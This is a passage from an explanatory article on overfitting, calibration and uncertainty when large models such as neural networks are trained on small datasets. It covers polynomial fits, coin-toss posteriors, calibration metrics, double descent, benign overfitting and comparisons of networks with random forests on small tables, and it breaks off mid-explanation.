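# Overfitting and unreliable uncertainty in large models trained on few data points, and what priors and ensembles change

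## What do overfitting, a prior and calibration mean?

A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training so that the formula's outputs match past cases. A straight line has two parameters. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, may have millions or billions, while a dataset in medicine or chemistry often holds a few hundred cases. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than training observations. Infinitely many settings of the parameters usually reproduce those observations exactly but give different predictions for other cases. The setting reached in training may follow accidents of the sample and so predict new cases badly, which is called overfitting. The network's predicted probabilities may also be much too close to 0 or 1. The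 two main kinds of remedy are to specify in advance which settings are plausible (a prior) and to average the predictions of many models (an ensemble).

### A curve through ten noisy points

Take ten inputs x, evenly spaced between 0 and 1, compute sin(2πx) for each, and add a small random error. The sine curve is the true function. The added errors are noise, the part of the outcome that the inputs do not determine, and the ten resulting pairs are the training data. A polynomial of degree m,

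f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + wₘxᵐ,

has m + 1 parameters. Least squares picks the values that minimise the training error, the average squared gap between the curve and the ten points. The real aim is a small error on unseen cases, and the test error, measured on fresh points from the same source, serves as an estimate of it.

A straight line fits both the training points and the fresh points poorly, which is called underfitting. A cubic follows the sine closely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows with an explicit formula that a polynomial of degree K − 1 can always pass through K points exactly, random fluctuations included. A ninth-degree polynomial, with ten coefficients, can therefore pass through all ten training points, which is called interpolation. Its training error is zero, but its test error is large because the curve swings far from the sine between the points, most of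 all near the ends. It swings because its huge positive and negative terms cancel at the training inputs but cancel much less well in between. Its largest coefficient exceeds a million in size, compared with about 25 for the cubic.

Capacity is the range of functions that a model can produce. The ninth-degree polynomial has more capacity than the cubic, since it includes every cubic as a special case. It could therefore have produced a good curve, but least squares selected the wild one because its training error was lower. Regularisation changes which curve is selected by adding a penalty on large coefficients, here λ(w₀² + w₁² + … + w₉²), to the error. With a suitable λ, the largest coefficient drops to about 92 and the curve follows the sine again. If λ is too large, the curve flattens and underfits.

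*Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review, notes that people use "overfitting" both for a suspiciously close fit to the training data and for the poor prediction that may follow. It is safer to call an exact fit "interpolation" and keep "overfitting" for poor prediction, because some interpolating networks predict well. Test error can even fall again as a model grows past the size at which it first interpolates, which is called double descent.

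Bias and variance describe the damage more exactly. Imagine repeating the experiment many times, with ten new noisy points and a new fit each time. At any input x,

expected squared error = σ² + (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The middle term is the squared bias. Straight lines come out much the same in every repetition and wrong in the same way, so their bias is high and their variance low. Ninth-degree curves differ wildly from one repetition to the next. At the ten training inputs themselves the variance of a least-squares polynomial averages σ²(m + 1)/10, which gives σ²/5 for the line and only σ² for degree nine; between those inputs it can be far larger. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces much of the textbook intuition about bias and variance to errors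 at the same inputs, whereas machine learning measures errors at new ones.

### Noise and ignorance

Many tasks call for a probability, such as the chance that it will rain tomorrow or that a tumour is malignant. A probabilistic prediction assigns a probability to every possible outcome or, where the outcome is a quantity, gives a distribution or an interval. Such a prediction should stay away from 0 and 1 for two reasons: noise, called aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance of the true function, called epistemic uncertainty. In the polynomial example, the scatter of the points around the sine is aleatoric, and doubt about where the curve runs between them is epistemic. More training points reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

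The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can move. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature of each case can shrink the aleatoric part, which is supposedly irreducible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that machine-learning papers use each term for several conflicting quantities, so a reported figure for "epistemic uncertainty" is hard to interpret without its formula.

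### A coin tossed three times

Suppose a coin lands heads three times in three tosses, and let ν be its long-run share of heads. The simplest estimate of ν is 3/3 = 1, which makes tails impossible. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over ν assumed before the tosses. A convenient choice is the Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to ν^(α−1) × (1−ν)^(α−1); with α = 1 it is flat, and larger α concentrates it around one half. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed tosses, here ν³, and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated distribution over ν. For s heads in N tosses, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, give its mean and variance:

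mean = (s + α)/(N + 2α), variance = mean × (1 − mean)/(N + 2α + 1).

After three heads in three tosses, the flat prior gives a mean of 4/5 = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With α = 10, the mean is 13/23, or 0.57. As α shrinks towards zero, the mean returns to 1 and the variance to 0, and Grefsrud and colleagues observe that a single toss would already produce this total certainty. The prior works like 2α imaginary tosses, half of them heads, so it has a large effect when there are only three real tosses. After 2,400 heads in 3,000 tosses, the flat prior and the prior with α = 10 both give a mean of 0.80.

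The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for new tosses, averaged over the posterior. For the next toss, the predicted probability of heads is the posterior mean, which is 0.8 under the flat prior. For the next three tosses, averaging gives three tails a probability of 1/35, about 2.9%, whereas plugging in the single value ν = 0.8 gives 0.2³, or 0.8%. Using a single best estimate leaves out the uncertainty about ν and so makes surprising results look too rare.

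Under the flat prior, a coin with 240 heads in 300 tosses also has a 0.80 probability of heads on its next toss, but the standard deviation of ν is 0.02 instead of 0.16. The noise is the same and most of the ignorance is gone, but the forecast of 0.80 alone doesn't show this.

### Scoring the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For a yes-or-no outcome Y and a predicted probability p, this means

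P(Y = 1 | p = s) = s for every value s.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. In an example from *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), ten predictions at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven turn out correct, but a single prediction at 0.7 is bound to be off by 0.3 or 0.7.

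An invented example illustrates most of the measures. A model gives 50 patients a risk of 0.9 and another 50 a risk of 0.1. In the first group, 35 patients (70%) have the disease, and in the second, 15 (30%) do, so the base rate, the share of all patients who have it, is 50%. If we classify patients with a risk above 0.5 as ill and the rest as healthy, we are right for 70 of the 100.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

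ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − mean predicted probability|.

Here it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses the version common in machine learning, which compares the probability of the predicted class with the share of correct predictions. That version also gives 0.20 here.

The calibration slope is the number b in a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions,

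logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The logit of the predicted 0.9 is 2.20 and that of the observed 0.7 is 0.85, so the slope is b = 0.85/2.20 = 0.39. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. Overfitting typically pushes the slope below 1. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, four COVID-19 risk models had slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37 on patients in low- and middle-income countries. These slopes are consistent with overfitting but do not prove it. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart-disease model developed on 5,677 patients that had a slope of 0.63 on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck (base rate 44%). It lists differences between patient populations and measurement error among the other causes of bad calibration.

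Two further scores judge each prediction against its outcome without any bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln(probability given to what happened),

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)², with y = 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not.

If an event predicted with probability 0.8 occurs, it adds 0.22 to the NLL sum and 0.04 to the Brier sum. With a predicted probability of 0.01, it would add 4.6 and 0.98, and with 0 the NLL would be infinite. (Brier's original version sums over both classes, which doubles the Brier figures.) Both scores are strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best score on average.

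The table compares the invented model with two alternatives. The first divides the model's logits by 2.6, a correction called temperature scaling, which changes predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The second, in the last column, predicts the base rate for everyone. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half.

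| Base rate 50% | Risks 0.9 and 0.1 | Risks 0.7 and 0.3 | Risk 0.5 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0.39 | 1 | undefined |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| NLL | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The original model ranks patients better than chance, yet its Brier score only equals that of a constant 0.5 forecast, and its NLL is worse. The constant is perfectly calibrated because it matches the base rate, but it can't help anyone choose between patients. A constant forecast of the base rate has a Brier score of base rate × (1 − base rate), so a score of 0.09 is very good when half the patients are ill but no better than the constant's when a tenth are. Accuracy also depends on the base rate, since declaring everyone healthy is 99% accurate when 1% of patients are ill.

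Real models can also rank patients well but be miscalibrated. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports ADNEX's results on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUROC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were good, but there were 23% more cancers than the sum of the predicted risks. The paper points out that dividing every risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold often recommended for advanced surgery.

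A network's probabilities can also overfit while its accuracy is still improving. Once the network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower its training NLL further only by making its probabilities more extreme. Guo and colleagues observed this overfitting in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 50,000 training images. Late in training, the test NLL got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

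Part of any score comes from noise in the outcomes, which even a perfect model cannot remove. In a constructed example with ten cases and three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues split a Brier score of 0.71 (on the original, doubled scale) into 0.26 that a perfect model would remove and 0.45 due to noise. The split requires the true probabilities, which real datasets do not contain.

For quantities such as a price or a blood pressure, the counterpart of calibration is coverage:

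coverage = (number of true values inside their stated intervals)/n.

If 14 of 20 new values fall inside their 95% intervals, coverage is 70% and the intervals are probably too narrow. Intervals can reach 100% coverage just by being very wide, so coverage should be reported with their average width.

### What makes a dataset small

The ratio of observations to parameters is a poor guide to whether a dataset is small, even though the ninth-degree polynomial that fails on ten points does well on a hundred. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) fits three polynomials to three regression problems with training sets of varying size. One has degree 2, one has degree 15, and one has degree 15 with a penalty γʲwⱼ² (γ > 1) that grows with the power j. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others at every size, even the smallest, although it always had 16 coefficients.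 The penalty is equivalent to a prior, because minimising the negative log-likelihood plus the penalty gives the most probable polynomial under a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2γʲ) on coefficient j.

The amount of data a model needs also depends on the noise in the outcomes and the number of features. Four noise-free points determine a cubic, but when outcomes are noisy, doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples the number of observations needed for the same precision. In a study of ten patients with 2,000 features that are pure coin flips, about two features will match a yes-or-no outcome in every patient by chance. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues tie the sample size a model needs to the number of predictors considered, and think it reasonable not to develop a model at all when the dataset is small.

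When the outcome is yes or no, the number of cases with the rarer outcome limits how many predictors a model can reliably use. Under an old rule of thumb, a model needs ten of these cases, called events, for each predictor. A dataset of 5,000 patients with a base rate of 1% contains 50 events, enough for five predictors. A dataset of only 200 patients, half of them ill, contains 100 events, enough for ten predictors.

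## Why can a large network memorise a small dataset, and when does that do harm?

The ninth-degree polynomial could pass through its ten points because it had one coefficient for each. Networks with a million weights can also fit the labels of tens of thousands of images exactly, even when those labels are meaningless. When trained on real labels, they often classify new images well despite the exact fit. The harm depends on which of the many exact fits training selects and on where fitting the noise changes the predictions.

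### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in the CIFAR-10 benchmark with a class drawn at random. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained several standard networks on the random labels without changing any training setting. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation.

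| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

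Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. The convolutional networks also fitted images of random pixels, and they began to fit these sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because random images differ more from one another than real images of the same class do. On ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.2% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set.

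These results ruled out the standard explanation of why networks predict well. In classical learning theory, if a family of functions is too small to fit arbitrary labels, every function in it has a training error close to its test error once there are enough data. A million-parameter network can represent a huge family of functions, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain how the random labels show that training is not limited to a small part of it. If it were, the networks would have failed to fit those labels, and their training error showed no such failure. The classical theorems remain true, but their conditions do not hold here.

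Explicit regularisation does not explain why these networks generalise either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%, but the unregularised network was still far better than guessing. Even with dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted 91% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which did not manage to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

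Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a share of the labels. The network fitted every training set perfectly, but its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching 90% when all of them were random. So a network can memorise some wrong labels and still learn from the right ones.

The paper proves that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any n targets, where d is the number of input features. For 200 patients with 30 features, that is only 430 weights. In the construction, a weighted sum of the features places the patients in order along a line. Each patient gets one hidden unit, which outputs zero for everyone earlier in the order and a growing positive number from that patient onwards. The output weights can then be set one at a time, in the same order, so that each new weight fits the next patient's target without changing the earlier fits.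 The proof shows only that such weights exist, and training usually finds different ones.

### Two observations and three weights

A system small enough to solve by hand shows what the data leave open. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and let the training data be the input (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with target 2. An exact fit must satisfy

w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2.

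Two equations cannot fix three weights. The solutions are

w = (0, 1, 1) + t(1, 1, −1) = (t, 1 + t, 1 − t) for any number t,

because the direction (1, 1, −1) has a product of zero with both training inputs. Moving along it changes no training prediction. For the new input (1, 1, 0), however, the prediction is w₁ + w₂ = 1 + 2t, which can be any number at all. Some other predictions are fixed. The input (1, 1, 2) is the sum of the two training inputs, so every exact fit predicts 3 for it.

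One way to choose among the exact fits is to take the one with the smallest weights. The sum of squared weights is

t² + (1 + t)² + (1 − t)² = 2 + 3t²,

which is smallest at t = 0. This minimum-norm fit is w = (0, 1, 1), and it predicts 1 for the input (1, 1, 0).

Gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the same fit without any instruction to keep the weights small. Each step changes the weights by

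−η × [(error on case 1) × (1, 0, 1) + (error on case 2) × (0, 1, 1)],

where η is the step size and an error is the prediction minus the target. Starting from zero with η = 0.1, the errors are −1 and −2, so the first step gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The second gives (0.16, 0.35, 0.51). Every step adds multiples of the training inputs, so the weights always have the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, b, a + b) and never move along (1, 1, −1). An exact fit of that form requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 2, hence a = 0, b = 1 and w = (0, 1, 1) again. If training starts from (1, 1, −1) instead of zero, that component stays in the weights for good. The result is then (1, 2, 0), which fits the data equally well and predicts 3 for (1, 1, 0).

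Which fit has the smallest norm also depends on the units of the features, even when the data and the learning rule stay the same. If the third feature is recorded in units ten times smaller, both training inputs have a 10 in third place. A small third weight then has a large effect, so the minimum-norm fit relies more on that feature. This fit has t = −0.49 and predicts 0.01 for (1, 1, 0). With units ten times larger than the original, the prediction is 2.94.

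The optimiser also affects which exact fit training reaches. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) notes that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, selects in various settings the exact fit whose largest weight is smallest. For a linear model with a single training input (2, 1) and target 5, plain gradient descent from zero gives the weights (2, 1), while minimising the largest weight gives (5/3, 5/3) and minimising the sum of absolute weights gives (2.5, 0).

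### From three weights to a network

Such a preference among exact fits is called implicit regularisation when it comes from the training procedure or the model's form instead of a penalty. The argument above does not apply directly to networks, because their output is not a linear function of the weights, but it applies approximately to very wide ones. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe the limit in which the hidden layers become infinitely wide under the standard scaling of the starting weights. Each weight then barely moves during training, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Training is equivalent to regression with fixed features, and for squared error it ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights. This is often called the lazy regime.

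Practical networks often operate far from that limit. In the feature-learning or rich regime, the hidden layers change during training, so the features depend on the labels. In Wilson's example of predicting the angle of a face in a photograph, two faces at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a trained network can represent them as similar. Lavie and colleagues say that such adaptation can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial features suit the task poorly. It also limits the theory, because one can no longer work out from the inputs alone which predictions the data will leave free, as one can in the toy system. One would first have to know which features training will produce, and with few labels those features may partly reflect noise.

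The size of the weights is a poor guide to test error, even for models with fixed features. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. With raw pixels, the norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Comparing norms makes sense only within one set of features, as the change of units in the toy system also suggests.

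Researchers have not settled how much of the preference in networks comes from the optimiser. Wilson argues that the optimiser need not play a large part and points to experiments in which researchers repeatedly drew random weights until a set fit the training data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. On this view, weights that fit the data and predict well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit the data but predict badly. This method is too slow for large networks, so the evidence comes from small problems.

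In classification, the training NLL can keep falling after the classifications are right if the probabilities become more extreme. This happened with the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues. If a linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always makes the probabilities more extreme. Multiplying all the weights by five, for example, raises a probability of 0.88 to 0.99995 without changing any classification. Gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector as long as training continues, while the vector's direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin. Implicit regularisation can therefore favour a sensible boundary between the classes without stopping the probabilities from approaching 0 and 1. If some training labels are wrong, the model also ends up giving those labels probabilities near 1.

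### Why the test error peaks and falls again

Double descent follows from the same facts. Suppose the true outcome always equals x₁ and there are two training cases, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.9, −1). Their true outcomes are both 1, but noise changes the recorded targets to 1.1 and 0.9. Three models of increasing size use the first feature, the first two, and all three. When several solutions fit equally well, each model takes the one with the smallest norm. The test case is (1, 2, 0), whose true outcome is 1.

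| Model | No noise | Noise ±0.1 | Noise ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two weights | 1.00 | 3.10 | 5.20 |
| Two weights, penalty 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²) | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Three weights | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

With two weights and two cases, only one pair of weights fits the data exactly. The cases differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so fitting a difference of 0.2 in the targets takes a second weight of 2, and the first must drop to −0.9 to compensate. A small amount of noise therefore causes a large error. With three weights, the model can fit the same difference using smaller weights. A third weight of 0.07 accounts for most of the noise, and the prediction hardly changes when the noise doubles. The remaining error of about 0.5 arises instead because the first two features are nearly identical in the training data, and the minimum-norm fit divides the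 weight between them.

The table shows that the peak's height grows in proportion to the noise, and that without noise the two-weight model is perfect. A small regularisation penalty nearly removes the peak but adds some bias.

For larger problems there is an exact formula. Let n training cases have p features that are independent standard normal variables, and let the noise have variance σ². Averaged over training sets, the noise adds to the squared test error

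σ² × p/(n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ² × n/(p − n − 1) if p > n + 1.

With 100 cases, this is about σ² at 50 features, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. Past the peak, it falls from 11σ² at 110 features to σ² at 200 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. When p is close to n, some combination of features almost always varies very little across the training cases, like the second feature above, and fitting noise with that combination takes huge weights. The same formula means that more data can make predictions worse. Counting only the error from noise, an unregularised model with 100 features does much worse with 100 cases than with 50 or 200.

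Lavie and colleagues fit polynomials to noisy samples and show that, as the number of coefficients grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak where the number of coefficients equals the number of samples, and falls again. They use Legendre polynomials, whose average square between −1 and 1 is 1/(2j + 1) for degree j. A term of degree ten therefore needs a coefficient 4.6 times that of a constant to have the same average size, so high-degree terms contribute little to the minimum-norm fit. This explains why many more coefficients can help here. The ninth-degree polynomial with ten points did so badly because it has ten coefficients, which put it exactly at the peak. Lavie and colleagues had to tune the degree to get good predictions below the peak, but above it any sufficiently high degree worked well.

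Neural networks show the same pattern as their layers widen. Wilson plots it for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, together with the effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of weight directions that the data determine. That number rises until the network can fit the training set, then falls along with the test loss even as the parameter count grows. Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that for several methods, the second descent appears only because the horizontal axis shows the parameter count. When the axis shows an effective number of parameters instead, the curve returns to the classical U shape. Sterkenburg and colleagues, who report the objection, add that it does not address deep networks.

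### When fitting noise is nearly harmless

Well past the peak, with 100 cases and 1,000 standard normal features, noise adds only 0.11σ² to the expected test error. But the fit also loses most of the signal, because the minimum-norm weights lie in the space spanned by the training inputs. That space covers only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, so on average the weights miss 90% of the true function's variance. Fitting noise can be harmless only if the features that absorb the noise differ from the useful ones.

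Suppose that the outcome depends on five strong features of variance 1, and that there are also 20,000 irrelevant weak features of variance 0.001. The weak features of any two cases are nearly unrelated, so an exact fit can use each training case's weak features to absorb that case's noise, and this barely affects predictions for new cases. On the strong features, the minimum-norm exact fit behaves almost like a regression with a penalty λ(w₁² + … + w₅²), where λ is the total variance of the weak features, here 20,000 × 0.001 = 20. Fitting every training target exactly while still predicting like a regularised model is called benign overfitting.

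Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, prove when it occurs. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For the directions after the first k, they define two effective ranks,

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)/λ_{k+1}, R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)²/(λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few dominate. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The error due to noise is then, up to constant factors,

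σ² × (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Memorising noisy data does little harm only if the data have few strong directions relative to the number of cases, n, and very many weak ones. The total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction, r₀, must also be small compared with n, or the fit will lose the signal. If the number of strong directions, k*, exceeds a certain fraction of n, the noise adds error of order σ², the noise variance, even if the other conditions hold.

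In the example, k* = 5 and R_{k*} = 20,000. With 200 cases, the noise term is (5/200 + 200/20,000)σ² = 0.035σ², and the implicit penalty shrinks the strong weights by about a tenth, from 1 to 200/(200 + 20). With 20 cases, the noise term is 0.25σ² and the weights shrink by half. With 20,000 cases, the model is back at the peak. So a small sample makes it easy to have enough weak directions, but it makes everything else harder, because even five strong directions are many for 20 cases. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so we can't use it to show that any particular dataset of 200 cases is safe.

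The result depends on the kind of exact fit, and Barzilai and Shamir extend it to other norms. For the fit with the smallest maximum weight, which Adam sometimes selects, their sufficient condition is that the variance of each weak feature times the *square* of the number of weak features is much smaller than n. In the example that product is 400,000 and n is 200, so their guarantee does not apply. For the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, they prove that benign overfitting can fail. When inputs take only two values, plus or minus a constant, the excess error grows at least like σ² log n. Earlier positive results for this fit had assumed normally distributed inputs.

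Most small tabular datasets have few features, and the theory is less encouraging for such data. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) keep the number of features fixed and study the smoothest, or nearly smoothest, functions that fit noisy targets exactly. For a range of smoothness measures, the error stays above a positive constant however large the dataset becomes. A smooth function that fits a wrong target must also be wrong in a small neighbourhood around that point. More data make each neighbourhood smaller but add more of them, and their total volume does not shrink to zero.

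Tempered overfitting falls between benign overfitting and catastrophic overfitting, which makes predictions useless. It does limited damage, but the damage does not vanish. The classic example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training case. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, in training data and new cases alike, even a perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of the new labels. With plenty of data, the nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. According to results that Karhadkar and colleagues summarise, two-layer networks trained on n cases with some labels flipped overfit benignly when the number of features is at least of the order of n² log n, but show tempered overfitting with a single feature. For 200 cases, n² log n is about 210,000. Gene-expression data rarely have that many features, and a table of 30 clinical measurements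 has far fewer.

Exact fitting can do harm even when the targets contain no noise. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a linear model in which every input contains one strong signal coordinate of variance γ and d nuisance coordinates of variance 1. Take γ = 1,000, d = 50,000 and a single training case with target 1. The minimum-norm fit is a multiple of the training input, and about 98% of that input's squared length is nuisance. The fit therefore predicts exactly 1 while giving the signal only 2% of its correct weight. Its error on new cases is 0.96, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. Multiplying the weights by 49 lowers the test error to 0.05 but raises the prediction for the training case to 49. With γ = 100 and the same d, the exact fit has a test error of 0.25 after 500 cases, which the best combination of training inputs matches with only about 15. The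 training inputs are deliberately artificial, with nuisance parts exactly perpendicular to each other, and a nonlinear method can avoid this trade-off between fitting the training cases and predicting new ones.

### Does deep learning need its own explanation?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the success of large networks requires a new understanding of generalisation. Wilson disagrees. A Gaussian process, which places a prior directly on functions, reproduces their experiment with partly random labels: it fits every CIFAR-10 training label, and its test error gets gradually worse as more labels are random. A polynomial of degree 150, penalised in the same way as his degree-15 example, fits simple data smoothly and can also fit pure noise. A flexible model with a mild preference for simple functions is enough for all of this, he argues, and theory has covered such models for decades.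 For a function h chosen from a countable set, with a prior probability P(h) fixed before seeing the data, one old theorem bounds the error rate with probability 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

The bound on a network's error on new data depends on the prior probability of the function that training selects, not on how many functions the network can represent. If the prior favours functions with short descriptions, a trained network that compresses to a small file gets a good bound. Wilson cites a refined version of the bound that guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

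The bound is of little use with small datasets. A tiny model that compresses to 1,000 bits has ln(1/P(h)) of about 693. With 50,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.08. With 200 cases it is 1.32, which guarantees nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. For the square root to fall to 0.1 with 200 cases, the model would have to compress to less than two bits.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the explanation itself. The classical theorems give a guarantee for any family of functions with little capacity, whatever the data look like. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. The bound above holds for any prior, but it is tight only if the functions that fit the data also have high prior probability, which is an assumption about the problem. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the functions, much as the minimum-norm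 prediction for (1, 1, 0) changed from 0.01 to 2.94 with the units of one feature. They argue that calling the preferred functions simple makes a substantive assumption look like a general principle of method.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Wilson is right that memorisation, double descent and benign overfitting are not unique to deep networks, since linear models with a handful of weights show the first two and larger linear models show benign overfitting. He says that learned features are mostly what sets networks apart, and that it is not entirely clear why networks learn them so efficiently. But his bound does not explain why the built-in preferences of networks suit photographs or text. For that, he cites evidence that both networks and real-world data are biased towards short descriptions, which is the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues want justified.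 With only a few hundred cases, the built-in preferences determine a larger share of the predictions, and there are fewer data to reveal when those preferences are wrong.

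## How do large networks perform on small datasets?

We can't tell from theory how well a large network's inductive biases suit a small table of clinical or agricultural measurements, and experimental results are mixed. Large networks that memorise such tables are usually still useful classifiers, although in early comparisons they were somewhat less accurate on average than random forests. Their predicted probabilities are less reliable than their classifications. Retraining the same network on the same data can change one patient's predicted risk by ten percentage points or more.

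### Accuracy on 116 small tables

Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, trained one network design on 116 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that covers agriculture, credit scoring, health and engineering. The median dataset had 601 cases, a quarter had 208 or fewer, and the smallest had 10. The network had ten hidden layers of 100 units, which gives about 92,600 weights for a dataset with 15 features, the median number. Across the 116 datasets, it had an average of 155 parameters per training case.

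Every dataset got the same architecture, the same optimiser and 200 passes through the data, without any tuning. The networks typically reached 100% training accuracy after a couple of dozen passes. They were compared with random forests, which average many decision trees grown on resampled data. Each forest had 500 trees and used default settings. Random forests had ranked first among 147 classifiers in an earlier study of the same datasets, though that study included no networks with many layers.

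The forest was more accurate on 72 of the 116 datasets, and its average lead was 2.4 percentage points. Adding dropout, which here switched off a random 15% of the network's units at each training step, cut the forest's lead to 1.5 points. Both leads were statistically significant at the 1% level, but the difference between the networks with and without dropout was not. The forest's lead tended to be smallest on datasets with little noise.

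Results on individual datasets differed widely from these averages. On monks-2, the network was right 90.3% of the time and the forest 62.9%, below the 65.0% from always predicting the more common class. Monks-2 is an artificial puzzle in which a case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes take their first value. A network can count attributes with a weighted sum, whereas a decision tree splits on one attribute at a time and needs many splits to count them.

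Olson and colleagues concluded that deep networks can generalise well on small, noisy datasets despite memorising them. In the paper's NIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer called the average gaps quite large, noted that the networks were statistically inferior to the forests, and thought it "a rather weak finding" that their performance had not collapsed completely. The results are consistent with both views. They gave anyone choosing a method for a new tabular dataset in 2018 reason to start with the forest. But the untuned network was only 2.4 points behind, and the gap should have been far larger if 155 parameters per case made overfitting inevitable.

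### Splitting a trained network into smaller ones

Olson and colleagues also proposed an explanation: a memorising network may work like a forest, as an average of many classifiers whose mistakes partly cancel. To test it, they looked for such classifiers inside trained networks. For a yes-or-no outcome, the network's logit is a weighted sum of the 100 units in its last hidden layer,

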